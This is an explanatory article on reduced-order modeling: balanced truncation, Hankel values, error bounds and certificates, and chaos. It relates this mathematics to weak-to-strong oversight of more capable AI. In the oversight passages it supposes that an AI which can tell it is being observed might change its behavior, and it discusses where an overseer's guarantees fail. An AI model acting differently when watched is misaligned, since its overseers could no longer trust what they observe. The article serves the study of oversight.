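# What reduced-order modeling theory says about a weaker system tracking a stronger one

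## What it means for a small model to track a large one

Reduced-order modeling, or model order reduction, is a branch of applied mathematics and engineering that replaces a large mathematical model with a much smaller one. Engineers use it for power grids, airflow, aircraft structures and buildings, usually because the large model takes too long to run as often as they need it. The small model is never exact, so much of the theory concerns how far the two can differ. AI safety researchers have a similar problem. They want people, or a weaker AI, to supervise a more capable AI, which the field calls weak-to-strong oversight. There too a smaller system has to keep up with a larger one, which raises the question of whether the same mathematics applies.

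### A building and its thermostat

To predict the reading of one thermostat in a heated building, an engineer has to track the temperatures of the walls and floors as well as the air, because walls and floors store heat and release it hours later. The usual approach divides each wall into layers and assigns each layer one or two temperatures. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2020), in *A methodology for generating reduced-order models for large-scale buildings*, give the example of 30 zones with six surfaces each and three layers per surface. With two temperatures per layer and one for the air in each zone, the model has 30 × (6 × 3 × 2 + 1) = 1,110 temperatures.

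Those 1,110 numbers are the *state*. Anyone who knows them now, and knows the weather and heating to come, can calculate every later temperature without knowing the building's past. The *input* is whatever acts from outside: outdoor air, sunshine, radiators, people. The *output* is whatever someone chooses to watch, here a single reading. In the simplest case the equations are

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx

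where x is the state, u the input and y the output. The table of numbers A describes how heat moves between the layers, B how the input enters, and C how the reading depends on the state.

The output shows only part of the state. A thermostat may read 20 °C because the building has been warm all night, or because a heater has just warmed the air between cold walls. If the heating is then turned off, the readings in the two cases will soon differ.

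The *full model* is the large, accurate system to be approximated or followed. The *reduced model* is a smaller system that imitates chosen outputs of the full model. It has equations of the same form and receives the same input, but it has a much shorter state x_r and its own output y_r. Each entry of x_r usually combines many of the building's temperatures, so it doesn't correspond to a single location. Hesthaven, Peherstorfer and Unger (2026), in *Nonlinear model reduction for transport-dominated problems*, give two reasons why this can work. The full model's solutions tend to vary in a structured way, so a few numbers can describe them. The reduced model also has to be built only once, and it then saves computation on every run.

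Kim and colleagues applied the idea to a 59-zone commercial building in Philadelphia. Their full model had over 4,000 state variables, 151 inputs and 59 outputs, one for the heating or cooling each zone needed to hold its set temperature. They cut the state to 354 variables. Over a simulated year, the peak heating load was 341.56 kW in the full model and 340.65 kW in the reduced model, a difference of about 0.3 percent. The commercial simulator they used as a benchmark gave 327.20 kW. Most of the disagreement with the simulator therefore came from the full model, mainly its treatment of windows, and hardly any came from the reduction.

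That separation holds generally, because reduction error is the difference between two models and doesn't measure how far either is from reality. Berthomieu and Boyer (2012), in *Time-Varying Linear Model Approximation*, measured both gaps for a closed, uninhabited flat on Réunion. Their full and reduced models differed by less than 0.2 °C, while the full model differed from the measured living-room temperature by up to about 1.2 °C. An *error bound*, a proven ceiling on the gap between the full model's output and the smaller system's, would have covered only the first of these differences.

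*Tracker* is the broader term for any weaker system meant to follow a stronger one, whether or not it was derived from the stronger system's equations.

### Running alone and running with data

Suppose an engineer gives the reduced building model Monday's temperatures and a weather forecast, then lets it run alone until Friday. Each step starts from the result of the last one, so early errors carry into later steps. Alternatively, the engineer could supply the real thermostat reading every ten minutes and shift the model's state toward it. The model receives weather data in both cases, but it receives output from the building, the system it is tracking, only in the second.

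Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, make the same distinction for neural networks that learn to forecast. In open-loop mode the network receives true data at every step, and in closed-loop mode it receives its own last prediction. They train the network in open loop but evaluate it in closed loop. A network that predicts one step well from true data may still drift off course when it has only its own predictions as input.

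Control engineers have long built trackers that use data. IEEE's *Reduced Order Systems*, an overview from the engineering society, describes *observers*, small models that estimate a system's unmeasured states and use its measured outputs to correct the estimate. A simple version of the idea is *nudging*. If u is now the true state and v the tracker's estimate of it, Li and Sanz-Alonso (2026), in *Continuous Data Assimilation with Learned Surrogate Dynamics*, write the tracker as

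dv/dt = F_M(v) − μ(I v − I u)

Here F_M is the tracker's own model of the dynamics, which may be wrong, and I stands for the part of the state that the instruments measure. The number μ sets how strongly the data correct the estimate. With the correct model and good enough observations, the estimate converges to the true state exponentially fast from any starting point. If the model is imperfect, the error shrinks just as steadily, but only to a level that depends on the model's error and the noise in the data.

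### Four properties that decide how hard the job is

A system is *stable* if small disturbances die away. In steady weather, for example, the temperatures in an unheated building settle to the same values wherever they started. In the linear equations above, each eigenvalue of A is the growth rate of one *mode*, a pattern that keeps its shape while it grows or fades. The system is stable when every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

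A system is *nonlinear* if its response to combined inputs is not always the sum of its responses to each one, so doubling the input may not double the response. Buildings are slightly nonlinear. Their surfaces radiate heat in proportion to the fourth power of their temperature, and Kim and colleagues had to replace that law with a straight-line approximation before they could use linear methods.

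In systems with finitely many state variables, *chaos* requires nonlinearity. Two almost identical starting states of a chaotic system separate exponentially while the motion as a whole stays within bounds. The average rate of separation is the *Lyapunov exponent* λ, so a small gap d grows roughly as d·e^(λt). A positive λ is the usual sign of chaos. The inverse of λ, the Lyapunov time, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. For the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of atmospheric convection, Magri and colleagues compute an exponent of 0.905. At that rate, an error of one millionth reaches size one after about 15 time units. Starting a thousand times more accurately adds fewer than 8 time units, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the improvement in accuracy.

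*Non-normality* is less familiar, and it can catch out someone who has checked that a system is stable. Consider two quantities that obey

da/dt = −a + 100b,  db/dt = −2b

Both eigenvalues are negative (−1 and −2), so every disturbance eventually decays. Yet if a starts at 0 and b at 1, a climbs to 25 before it decays. This happens because the two modes point along almost the same line, and the small starting disturbance is the sum of two large modes that nearly cancel. The modes decay at different speeds, so they stop cancelling and a grows. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) calls this non-normal amplification. It cannot happen in a system whose modes are perpendicular. Changing the 100 to 0 leaves the eigenvalues the same but removes the growth. *Sylvester's Theorem and Reduced Linear Systems* (2026) accordingly treats claims about stability and claims about short-term response separately,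 and adds that a reduced model need not inherit the full model's short-term response.

### Four kinds of faithfulness

"The small model tracks the large one" can mean at least four things, and a small model can track the large one in one sense but not in another.

The most demanding sense of tracking is *the same trajectory within a stated error*, which means that the full state and the tracker's reconstruction of it stay within a stated distance of each other throughout a stated period. For the building, this covers every layer of every wall. It also requires a rule for turning a few reduced numbers back into thousands, and that rule can itself magnify small errors.

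Engineers more often require only that a chosen output match within a tolerance, |y − y_r| ≤ δ. According to the IEEE overview, this input-output match is the main test of a reduced model. It is much easier to achieve than matching the full state, because the tracker can leave out whatever barely affects the output. But the rest of the state goes unchecked, so a tracker could match a thermostat reading all week and still have the wall temperatures wrong.

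In chaotic systems, both of these fail after a while. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) puts the limit at a few Lyapunov times and tests for *the same long-run statistics* instead. It runs a learned model from 500 starting states for 50 Lyapunov times, discards the beginning, and compares the distribution of the resulting 450,000 states with one from an accurate solver. The two distributions can agree even though no individual run does. Magri and colleagues explain that this happens in systems they call ergodic because every long run eventually visits all parts of the same set of states, so long-run averages do not depend on where the run began.

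The last kind is *the same verdict* on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a system stays within its safety limits. *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) shows how to reach a verdict using a bound on the difference between the two models' outputs. Say a room is unsafe above 30 °C and the reduced model's reading is within 0.5 °C of the full model's. The full model is safe if the reduced reading never passes 29.5 °C, and unsafe if it passes 30.5 °C. If the highest reading falls in between, the result is undecided, and a reduced model with more variables is needed. Without a bound, we can't tell how far to shift the limit, and Tran and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reduced model cannot support a formal safety check, even if it looks accurate. Their verification software could not finish within two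 hours on a 270-variable model of the International Space Station, but took about 85 seconds in total to build and check a 10-variable version with a bound.

These senses are partly nested. An error bound on the trajectory gives an error bound on any output computed from it, which in turn settles the verdict unless the output is close to the limit. Statistical accuracy is separate, because a model can predict how often a room will overheat over ten years without predicting whether it will overheat on Thursday.

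### Worst case and average

Any of the four can be stated as a worst-case guarantee or as average performance. A *worst-case guarantee* covers every input and every starting state in a declared set. *Average performance* is the mean error over a sample of cases, which can be small even if errors are very large on cases that are rare in the sample or missing from it.

For the Philadelphia building, the reduced model agreed closely with the full one over a year of typical local weather. Balanced truncation, which has a proven error bound for stable linear systems, needed more computing than was practical for over 4,000 variables, so Kim and colleagues used a method that scales well. They acknowledge that their method does not ensure that the reduced model is stable and has no reliable rule for how many variables are enough.

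In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained a neural network on the Lorenz system until its average relative error on 8,000 test points was below 5 percent. When run on its own, the network produced orbits unlike almost any real one, and its long-run statistics were wrong. A second network, also trained to match how the dynamics respond to small changes in the state, got the statistics nearly right. The distance between the true and learned distributions was about 19 for the first network and 0.7 for the second, even though their average errors on the usual test were comparable.

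Guarantees can also be too loose to be useful, and they cover only the conditions they assume. For the 10-variable space-station model, a general formula correctly bounded the input-driven error at 1.7, but the output's safe range was only ±0.0005, so the bound could not show whether the output stayed within it. A direct numerical calculation put the same error below 0.0001. Tran and colleagues also confined the station's three inputs to narrow ranges, one of them between 0.9 and 1, and their conclusion is no longer guaranteed if a real input leaves its range.

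### The oversight question in these terms

We can treat the stronger AI as the full model and the overseer, a person or a weaker AI, as the tracker. The input is everything the stronger AI receives, such as instructions, documents and the results of its actions. The output is the part of its behavior that the overseer watches. The state is whatever in the system and its memory determines what it does next. The overseer is running alone when it forecasts the AI's conduct before deployment, and running with data when it reads the AI's work as it appears. The question is which kind of faithfulness an overseer of limited size can achieve, over what period, with how much data, and whether that faithfulness is guaranteed or holds only on average.

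This translation is an inference that does not appear in any of the works above, but it suggests where to look. An overseer mostly aims to reach a verdict, so it need not reproduce the stronger AI's reasoning, just as the 10-variable model did not reproduce the space station. A separate theory covers what the overseer does need to know. But the shifted limit depended on a proven δ, and a good record on ordinary tasks does not prove one.

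The theorems concern physical and mathematical systems. Hesthaven and colleagues survey models of quantities that vary over time and over one to three dimensions of space. Tran and colleagues assume linear equations. Li and Sanz-Alonso allow nonlinear ones, but require that the system lose energy in a way that keeps its motion bounded. Showing that a language model acting as an agent meets any of these conditions would require separate evidence. An AI that can tell when it is being observed might also change its behavior, whereas a building does not behave differently because someone is modeling it.

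## Theorems for stable linear systems: an error known in advance

Kim and colleagues could check their reduced building model only by running it beside the full one. An engineer who reduces a stable linear system of moderate size by *balanced truncation* can calculate an upper bound on the error before running either model. This method ranks the system's internal directions by how much each contributes to the input's effect on the output, then keeps the highest-ranked and drops the rest. *A Tutorial on Hankel-Norm Approximations* (Glover, 1989) credits the method to a 1981 paper by Bruce Moore. Papers by Dale Enns and by Glover gave the error bound in 1984.

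### Reaching a state and seeing it

*A Balanced Truncation Primer* (Rahn, 2001) gives the example of a pendulum with a tank of liquid at its free end. The input is a torque at the pivot, and the output is the pendulum's angle. An exact model needs a very long state to track the sloshing liquid, even though only the angle matters. The liquid can slosh in many patterns, but the torque barely excites some of them, and some barely move the pendulum.

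Balanced truncation measures these two properties with two tables of numbers, the *controllability Gramian* P and the *observability Gramian* Q:

P = ∫ e^(At) B Bᵀ e^(Aᵀt) dt,  Q = ∫ e^(Aᵀt) Cᵀ C e^(At) dt

Here e^(At) is the matrix that advances a state by time t when there is no input, and a raised T means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Both integrals run from zero to infinity. Engineers usually find P and Q by solving the equations AP + PAᵀ + BBᵀ = 0 and AᵀQ + QA + CᵀC = 0.

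Both tables can be interpreted in terms of energy. The *energy* of a signal is the integral of its square over time, which need not be physical energy, and its *size* is the square root of its energy. Suppose an engineer wants to drive the system from rest to the state x. In *Coarse graining and control theory model reduction*, Reynolds derives the minimum input energy needed, which is xᵀP⁻¹x. If the engineer then switches the input off, the output that follows has energy xᵀQx. So P determines which states take little energy to reach, and Q determines which states have a strong effect on the output.

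Rahn first removes any directions that inputs cannot reach or that never affect the output, because deleting them does not change the response to any input. Any further deletion reduces accuracy.

Rahn warns against using either Gramian alone to decide which directions to delete. Suppose one direction has a P value of 10,000 and a Q value of 0.0001. A given movement along it barely changes the output, but even a weak input moves the system so far along it that the total effect is considerable. In another direction, with a P value of 0.01 and a Q value of 1, the same movement changes the output far more, but the total effect is smaller because inputs hardly move the system that way. Each value also depends on the choice of units. If an engineer measures a variable in units one tenth as large, its P value grows a hundredfold and its Q value shrinks a hundredfold, but their product stays the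 same.

### Balancing and cutting

The remedy is a change of coordinates that turns the two Gramians, P and Q, into the same diagonal matrix, with entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ. Such a change exists for any system left after the first deletions. The entries are called the *Hankel singular values*. They equal the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ, so they don't depend on the choice of units or coordinates. In the example just given, the first direction has the value 1 and the second has 0.1.

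In the new coordinates, moving the state one unit along direction i takes an input energy of at least 1/σᵢ. If the input then stops, the system produces an output energy of σᵢ. The output energy is therefore σᵢ² times that minimum input energy, and the output's size is σᵢ times the input's. Each σᵢ measures how strongly direction i carries past inputs into future outputs.

The engineer chooses a number r of variables to keep, such that σᵣ is strictly larger than σᵣ₊₁. The reduced model takes the top-left r-by-r block of the new A, the first r rows of the new B and the first r columns of the new C. Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (2022), in *On the Tightness of the Balanced Truncation Error Bound*, credit Pernebo and Silverman with proving that this model is always stable. Kim and colleagues could not ensure stability for their model. Engineers also apply balanced methods to fluid flows, and *The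 Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) applies them to neural networks.

### The ceiling and the floor

The Enns–Glover bound limits the size of the output error:

size of (y − y_r) ≤ 2 (σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ) × size of u

Values that occur more than once count only once in the sum, because the proof removes one distinct value at a time. Removing a value σ adds an error of at most 2σ times the input's size. The remaining system is still balanced, so the same argument applies to the next value. The total error is at most the sum of these bounds.

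The multiplier on the right limits the *worst-case gain* of the error, the largest possible ratio of the error's size to the input's size. Suppose it is 0.2 and a heater runs at one unit of power for 100 hours. The input's size is then √100 = 10, so the error's size is at most 2, which is a root-mean-square error of at most 0.2 over the 100 hours. For a steady sine-wave input, the two models' responses, counting both amplitude and timing, can differ by at most 0.2 times the input's amplitude. The limit of 0.2 holds for runs of any length. But it restricts the error's total energy, not its value at each moment, so the error can still spike briefly. A safety check like that of Tran and colleagues needs a limit at every instant, which takes a further calculation.

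The same values also set a lower bound on the error gain, which is at least σᵣ₊₁ for any linear model with r variables. If an input drives both models until time zero and is then switched off, each model's later output depends only on its state at time zero. The r + 1 largest values correspond to r + 1 independent past inputs. Because the smaller model has only r variables, some nonzero combination of these inputs leaves all its variables at zero. Its output is then zero from that time on, while the full model's output is at least σᵣ₊₁ times the size of the input.

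This argument uses only the map from past inputs to future outputs, called the Hankel operator. The Hankel values are the singular values of this operator. They are also the Kolmogorov n-widths of the set of future outputs that past inputs of limited energy can produce.

Balanced truncation does not generally reach the floor. Glover writes that nobody had shown it to be optimal in any sense, though it comes close to the smallest possible worst-case gain. Another method is optimal if we count only the effect of past inputs on future outputs. Its error in that measure is exactly σᵣ₊₁, as MOR Wiki's *Hankel-Norm Approximation* explains. Adamjan, Arov and Krein solved this approximation problem in 1971, and Glover's 1984 paper described all the solutions and bounded their worst-case gain. *All optimal Hankel-norm approximations and their L∞ error bounds in discrete-time* (2005) extends that bound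 to systems that change in steps rather than continuously. Reynolds writes that finding the best small model for the worst-case gain is mathematically unresolved.

### A system with two variables

A small case makes the theorem easy to check by hand. Take a system with Hankel values 1 and 0.1, with B and C both equal to (1, 1). A formula that Reiter and colleagues use gives its balanced form:

dx₁/dt = −0.5 x₁ − 0.909 x₂ + u
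dx₂/dt = −0.909 x₁ − 5 x₂ + u
y = x₁ + x₂

Under a constant input of 1, the output settles at 2.2. Cutting the second variable leaves dx₁/dt = −0.5 x₁ + u with y = x₁, which settles at 2.0. The error of 0.2 is exactly twice the discarded value, so it reaches the bound, and no smaller bound would hold here.

No one-variable model can have an error below 0.1, half the error of truncation. Two other methods also produce one-variable models, and both add a direct path from input to output. *Singular perturbation* assumes that the second variable adjusts instantly, whereas truncation deletes it. The Hankel-norm method spreads the error evenly over slow and fast inputs.

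| One-variable model | Steady output | Error for constant input | Error for very fast input | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced truncation: dx/dt = −0.5x + u, y = x | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Singular perturbation: dx/dt = −0.335x + 0.818u, y = 0.818x + 0.2u | 2.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hankel-norm: dx/dt = −0.409x + 0.909u, y = 0.9x + 0.1u | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Hankel-norm model's error equals the lower bound here, so no linear one-variable model can do better. Singular perturbation gets every steady reading right, so someone who tested it only with constant inputs would find no error, but its worst-case error is the same as truncation's.

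In a system with one input and one output, each Hankel value carries a plus or minus sign, which shows whether its direction raises or lowers the steady output. Reiter and colleagues explain that if all the discarded directions have the same sign, their errors add up and the total error equals the bound. If the signs differ, the errors can partly cancel. In a four-variable test with values 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the last two signs were negative. Cutting to one variable gave an error of 1.78 against a bound of 2.22, while cutting to two gave an error of 0.22, equal to the bound.

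They found the pattern while studying a five-variable model of a power network with four generators. Its Hankel values are 11.63, 7.13, 0.035, 0.000085 and 0.00000004. The floor means that any one-variable linear model of this network has an error gain of at least 7.13. Balanced truncation gives an error gain of 0.07 with two variables and 0.00017 with three.

### When the values fall slowly

The power network is easy to reduce because its Hankel values drop steeply after the second. Suppose instead that a system has 1,000 variables and Hankel values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, and we keep the first ten. The floor on the error is 1/11, or about 0.09. The ceiling is twice the sum of the 990 discarded values, or about 9.1. The worst error the theorem allows for balanced truncation is therefore about a hundred times the lower limit for any ten-variable model.

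The error equals the ceiling of 9.1 if all the signs agree, as they do when A is symmetric and C equals Bᵀ. Under a constant input of 1, the full model's steady output is then about 15.0 and the reduced model's is 5.9. Each discarded value is small, but there are 990 of them, and their contributions to the error all have the same sign. To lower the ceiling to a tenth of the steady output, an engineer would have to keep about 470 of the 1,000 variables.

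If each value were instead half the one before it, starting from 1, ten variables would give an error floor of about 0.001 and a ceiling of about 0.004, even though the full system would still have 1,000 variables. For linear systems, then, how small a good tracker can be depends on how fast the Hankel values fall, much more than on the number of variables in the full model. If that carries over to AI oversight, which is an inference, then knowing that one system is a thousand times larger than its overseer would not be enough to tell whether the overseer can follow it.

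### Conditions of the guarantee

The theorem depends on each of its assumptions, which are that the engineer knows the full model, that the model is linear, stable and unchanging, that it starts at rest, and that someone chose the output before truncating the model.

Calculating the ceiling requires a known model, because the ceiling comes from A, B and C. An engineer who has only recorded inputs and outputs can still estimate a reduced model. *Nonparametric Finite Time LTI System Identification* (2019) proves that the balanced model with k variables depends only on the k largest singular values of a table of the system's responses, and on the patterns that go with them. But the ceiling depends on the discarded values, which are the smallest and therefore the hardest to tell apart from noise. Even when the equations of a very large model are known, engineers often have to approximate the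 Gramians. Liljegren-Sailer's *A time domain a posteriori error bound for balancing-related model order reduction* (2023) notes that the result is then an estimate rather than a proven bound.

The model's matrices A, B and C must stay constant for the bound to hold. If the owner of a building replaces its windows, the old Gramians no longer describe the building, and the engineer has to recalculate the bound.

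The error between two linear models grows in proportion to the input, so a single bound on the ratio of error to input holds for inputs of every size. In a nonlinear system, a small error under weak inputs doesn't imply a proportionate error under strong ones.

*Stability.* If some direction grows or never decays, the integrals that define the Gramians can become infinite. Reynolds proves that a version of the floor still holds over a limited time T. The proof adds enough artificial damping, a, to make the system stable, and uses the Hankel values of the damped system. The floor is then σᵣ₊₁(a) multiplied by a factor that depends on a, on T and on how much the original system can amplify a state in that time. For a system with perpendicular modes whose fastest growth rate is g, the factor is 1 − e^(−2(a−g)T), which approaches 1 as T grows. Instability therefore removes the usual ceiling on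 the error, but a floor still limits how accurate small models can be.

The bound assumes that the system starts at rest. It covers the error that inputs cause after the start, but not the error from a difference already inside the system. Suppose that in the two-variable system x₁ starts at 0, x₂ starts at 1 and there is no input. The bound on the error is then 0.2 × 0 = 0. But the full model's output has energy 0.1, and therefore a size of about 0.32, while the reduced model starts at zero and stays there.

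The error guarantee covers only the output chosen beforehand, because the observability Gramian depends on C. Reynolds describes a system in control theory as specified by an experiment, meaning the choice of what to drive and what to measure. A different choice gives different Hankel values. Suppose someone later attaches a gauge that reads ten times x₂. Under a constant input of 1, the gauge settles at about −2.4, but the one-variable truncated model can't compute that reading because it dropped x₂. Its 0.2 guarantee still holds for the original output. If this carries over to oversight, which is again an inference, an overseer's proof about the behavior it watches doesn't cover any other behavior.

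### Using the actual input

The standard error bound has to cover the worst possible input, so an engineer who already knows the input can usually get a tighter bound. Liljegren-Sailer approximates the input by a constant plus a small number of sine and cosine waves, typically at about ten frequencies, then bounds three parts of the error separately.

The long-run error for the waves follows directly from how differently the two models respond at each frequency. An observability Gramian for the pair of models limits the error at the start of the run, before the response to the waves has settled. This part also covers starting states other than rest, which the standard bound leaves out. The method uses twice the sum of the discarded values only for the remainder, the part of the input that the waves do not capture. The sum of the three limits is a proven bound. The engineer can calculate most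 of the quantities in it once, so a new input adds little work.

Liljegren-Sailer tested the new bound on two standard benchmarks. The first was a 349-variable model of a beam, which balanced truncation and singular perturbation reduced to between 2 and 30 variables. The new bound was about ten times tighter on average than the standard one. The second was a 120-variable model of a CD player, reduced to eight variables. This test was harder because the model started away from rest and the input jumped halfway through. Even 15 frequencies left about 10 percent of that input unexplained. With ten or more frequencies, the new bound overestimated the true error by less than a factor of ten, while the standard bound overestimated it by almost a factor of 100.

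The improvement requires knowing the input. A forecaster who doesn't yet know it must either use the standard bound or assume a set of likely inputs.

Enns proposed using such knowledge differently, by giving some frequencies more weight than others when ranking the internal directions. This suits an engineer who cares most about slow changes, for example. But the plain method's guarantees do not automatically carry over. In *New results on frequency weighted balanced reduction technique*, Sreeram, Anderson and Madievski give an example in which weighting both the input and the output of a stable system produces an unstable reduced model. They also present a modified version that always produces a stable reduced model and has an error bound.

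### A first step beyond linear systems

In a *bilinear* system, the input also multiplies the state. Hot water in a radiator is an example, because the heat it carries depends on the flow rate times the temperature. The equation gains one extra term for each input:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Σ Nᵢ x uᵢ

Earlier researchers had extended balanced truncation to such systems, but their Gramians gave reliable energy estimates only near the resting state and came with no error bound. Redmann (2018), in *Type II balanced truncation for deterministic bilinear control systems*, obtains an error bound by including a limit on the input in the Gramians. The engineer picks a number k and guarantees that the input's magnitude will never exceed it during the run. The calculation then replaces A with A + (k²/2)I, where I is the identity matrix, which treats the system as closer to instability than it is. If the altered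 system still meets a stability condition that accounts for the N matrices, the familiar bound holds. When the system starts from rest, the error's size is at most twice the sum of the distinct discarded values, times the input's size.

A case with one variable shows why the limit is necessary. Take

dx/dt = −0.5x + 0.6xu + u

With no input, x decays. With a constant input of 1, the terms containing x add up to +0.1x, so x grows without bound. The system is unstable for any constant input above 0.83. Redmann's condition requires k² < 1 − 0.6², so the theorem covers inputs of magnitude below 0.8 and gives no guarantee for larger ones. That range includes nearly all the constant positive inputs that keep this system stable.

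A higher k tends to raise the Hankel values, which loosens the error bound. Barely stable systems allow only small inputs. Redmann also shows how to relax the stability condition by rescaling the equations, but this lowers the permitted input further. The bound on the error's gain therefore does not hold for inputs of every size, whereas for a linear system it does.

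## Theorems for nonlinear systems: error certificates and why they loosen with time

According to *Nonlinear Balanced Truncation* (2023), finding an advance error bound like the one for linear systems is an open problem for nonlinear systems in general. Engineers can instead bound the error of a single run after it finishes. They put the reduced model's answer into the full model's equations and measure how far it is from satisfying them. This mismatch is called the *residual*, and an error bound computed from it is called an *error certificate*.

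### Checking an answer without solving the full model

The simplest case is a system that has settled, such as a building in constant weather. Its temperatures x satisfy Kx = q, where q lists the heat entering each layer and K describes how heat flows away. Suppose a reduced model gives the temperatures x̃. The residual r = q − Kx̃ is the heat that x̃ leaves unaccounted for. Because q = Kx, the residual also equals Ke, where e = x − x̃ is the unknown error.

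To turn r into a limit on e, the engineer needs K to be *coercive*. This means that eᵀKe ≥ c|e|² for every possible e, where the coercivity constant c is a positive number. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

c|e|² ≤ eᵀKe = eᵀr ≤ |e| |r|,  and therefore |e| ≤ |r| / c

If c is 2 and the residual has length 0.1, the error is at most 0.05.

The engineer can do this check without computing x, since multiplying K by x̃ takes far less work than solving for x. *Reduced Basis Methods* (Ohlberger and Rave, 2016) explains how to reduce the work further. K is often a weighted sum of a few fixed matrices, such as one for the walls and one for the windows, and only the weights change from case to case. The engineer can combine these matrices with the reduced model's building blocks once, in advance. With three matrices and 20 reduced variables, each later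 certificate takes a few thousand operations, whether the full model has a thousand variables or a million.

The engineer still needs K, q and a lower bound on c. Ohlberger and Rave write that good lower bounds are often available from the start. Otherwise, the *successive constraint method* derives them from values computed in advance for selected cases. The certificate would be invalid if the value used for c were too high, and loose if it were too low.

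The certificate can be loose even when c is exact. If K can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 100 and c is 1, an error of 0.01 in the most strongly stretched direction leaves a residual of 1. The certificate then gives 1, which is a hundred times the true error. The certificate can overstate the error by at most the ratio of the largest stretching factor to c.

Engineers also use certificates to build the reduced model. They compute one for each of many candidate settings, solve the full model only at the setting with the largest error bound, and add that solution to the building blocks.

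### Why the bound grows with time

In a system that changes over time, an error made now alters every later step. Let the full model be dx/dt = f(x), and let x̃ be the reduced model's reconstruction of the full state. The residual at each moment is

r = dx̃/dt − f(x̃)

which compares how fast the reconstruction moves with how fast the full equations would move a state at the same place. The error e = x − x̃ then changes at the rate f(x) − f(x̃) − r.

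The difference f(x) − f(x̃) can pull the two states together or push them apart. The *one-sided Lipschitz constant* L, also called the logarithmic Lipschitz constant, limits the push. It is the smallest number for which

(x − z)·(f(x) − f(z)) ≤ L |x − z|²

for every pair of states x and z in the region of interest. A positive L is the fastest rate at which the equations can drive two states apart. A negative L means that they always draw states together. The length of the error therefore grows no faster than L|e| + |r|, and solving that inequality gives

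|e(t)| ≤ e^(Lt) |e(0)| + ∫₀ᵗ e^(L(t−s)) |r(s)| ds

The error bound weights each past residual by exp(L × the time since it occurred). Billaud-Friess and Nouy (2016), in *Dynamical model reduction method for solving parameter-dependent dynamical systems*, derive a version in which L varies along the reduced model's path, which tightens the bound wherever errors grow more slowly in the full system.

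If the reduced model starts with no error and its residual always has length 0.01, the error bound at time t is 0.01 × (e^(Lt) − 1)/L, or 0.01 × t when L is zero.

| L | Bound at time 1 | Bound at time 5 | Bound at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.006 | 0.0099 | just under 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| +1 | 0.017 | 1.5 | 220 |

When L = −1, the error never exceeds 0.01, but when L = +1, the bound passes 1 after about 4.6 time units. Making the residual ten times smaller would delay this by only 2.3 time units.

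The true error sometimes grows as fast as the bound. In the system dx/dt = x, a constant residual of 0.01 produces an error of about 220 by time 10, so no valid bound that uses only L and the size of the residual can be lower.

### What the certificate requires

The engineer must be able to evaluate f at the reduced model's states and know L or an upper bound on it. L must also hold throughout a region containing both the reduced path and the true path, even though nobody has computed the true path. *Certified Reduced-Order Surrogates and Stability Margins in Viscous Incompressible Flow* (2026) meets these requirements for one class of fluid models by calculating the constant from the size of the reduced solution and an inequality that depends on the simulation grid and the shape of the domain.

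Reduced models learned from recorded runs are harder to certify. *Interpretable and flexible non-intrusive reduced-order models using reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) derives an exponential bound for one family of them. The bound requires f and its slopes, which many simulation programs don't provide, and in practice the method only approximates L. In a test on a 256-variable linear model of a drifting, spreading pulse, the error estimates stayed above the true error without greatly exceeding it. Error bounds remain an open problem for *operator inference*, a related way of learning reduced models.

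If this carries over to AI oversight, which is an inference, developers could measure something like a residual. They can put a stronger AI in a situation that the overseer forecast and compare what the AI does next with the overseer's forecast. L would be much harder to obtain, because it has to cover every pair of states in a region, including those that nobody has tested.

### Contracting systems

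A system is *contracting*, or *incrementally stable*, if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially when they receive the same input. A negative L guarantees this. With L = −1, a residual from five time units ago contributes less than 1 percent of its original size to the current bound.

Ordinary stability is a weaker property. In the system dx/dt = −x + x³, every state between −1 and 1 converges to zero. But a state at 0.90 initially moves toward zero faster than one at 0.95, so the gap between them widens at first, and a reduced model's error could grow in the same way.

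*Approximate reduction of dynamical systems* (2007) uses incremental stability to bound the error at every instant, which the balanced truncation bound does not do.

Contraction also allows a version of balanced truncation to keep its advance guarantee. Kawano (2021), in *Controller Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Generalized Differential Balancing*, considers systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + Bu,  y = Cx

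*Differential balancing* examines the gap between neighboring trajectories. The matrix J(x), which lists the slopes of f at the state x, determines how that gap changes. The engineer looks for two fixed positive definite matrices X and Y such that, at every state x,

J(x)X + XJ(x)ᵀ + BBᵀ ≤ 0,  YJ(x) + J(x)ᵀY + CᵀC ≤ 0

where "≤ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. In a linear system J(x) is always A, and equality gives the ordinary Gramians P and Q. The nonlinear requirement is much stricter, because one pair of matrices has to work at every state.

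In the one-variable system dx/dt = −x − x³ + u, the slope is never above −1, so X = 1/2 works everywhere, just as it does for the linear system dx/dt = −x + u. With +x³ instead of −x³, the slope is positive when |x| exceeds about 0.58, and no X works.

When X and Y exist, the engineer balances and truncates as before. Kawano proves that if the inequality for X holds with some margin, the full and reduced systems are both incrementally stable. The error bound from the linear case also requires that both models start at rest and that f, measured from the resting state, is an *odd* function, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x). Many mechanical systems have this symmetry, such as a pendulum, which swings the same way to the left and right. But adding −x² to the example gives dx/dt = −x − x² − x³ + u, which still contracts everywhere and has a suitable X, but the bound does not apply because f is no longer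 odd.

*Incremental balancing* compares pairs of trajectories that need not be close together. *Generalized incremental balanced truncation for nonlinear systems* presents a version that preserves stability and gives a computable error bound, but requires the same symmetry. Kawano and Scherpen (2019), in *Empirical Differential Gramians for Nonlinear Model Reduction*, use Gramians that depend on the trajectory and can be estimated from data. This avoids having to find one pair of matrices that works everywhere, but a ranking based on one run may not suit another.

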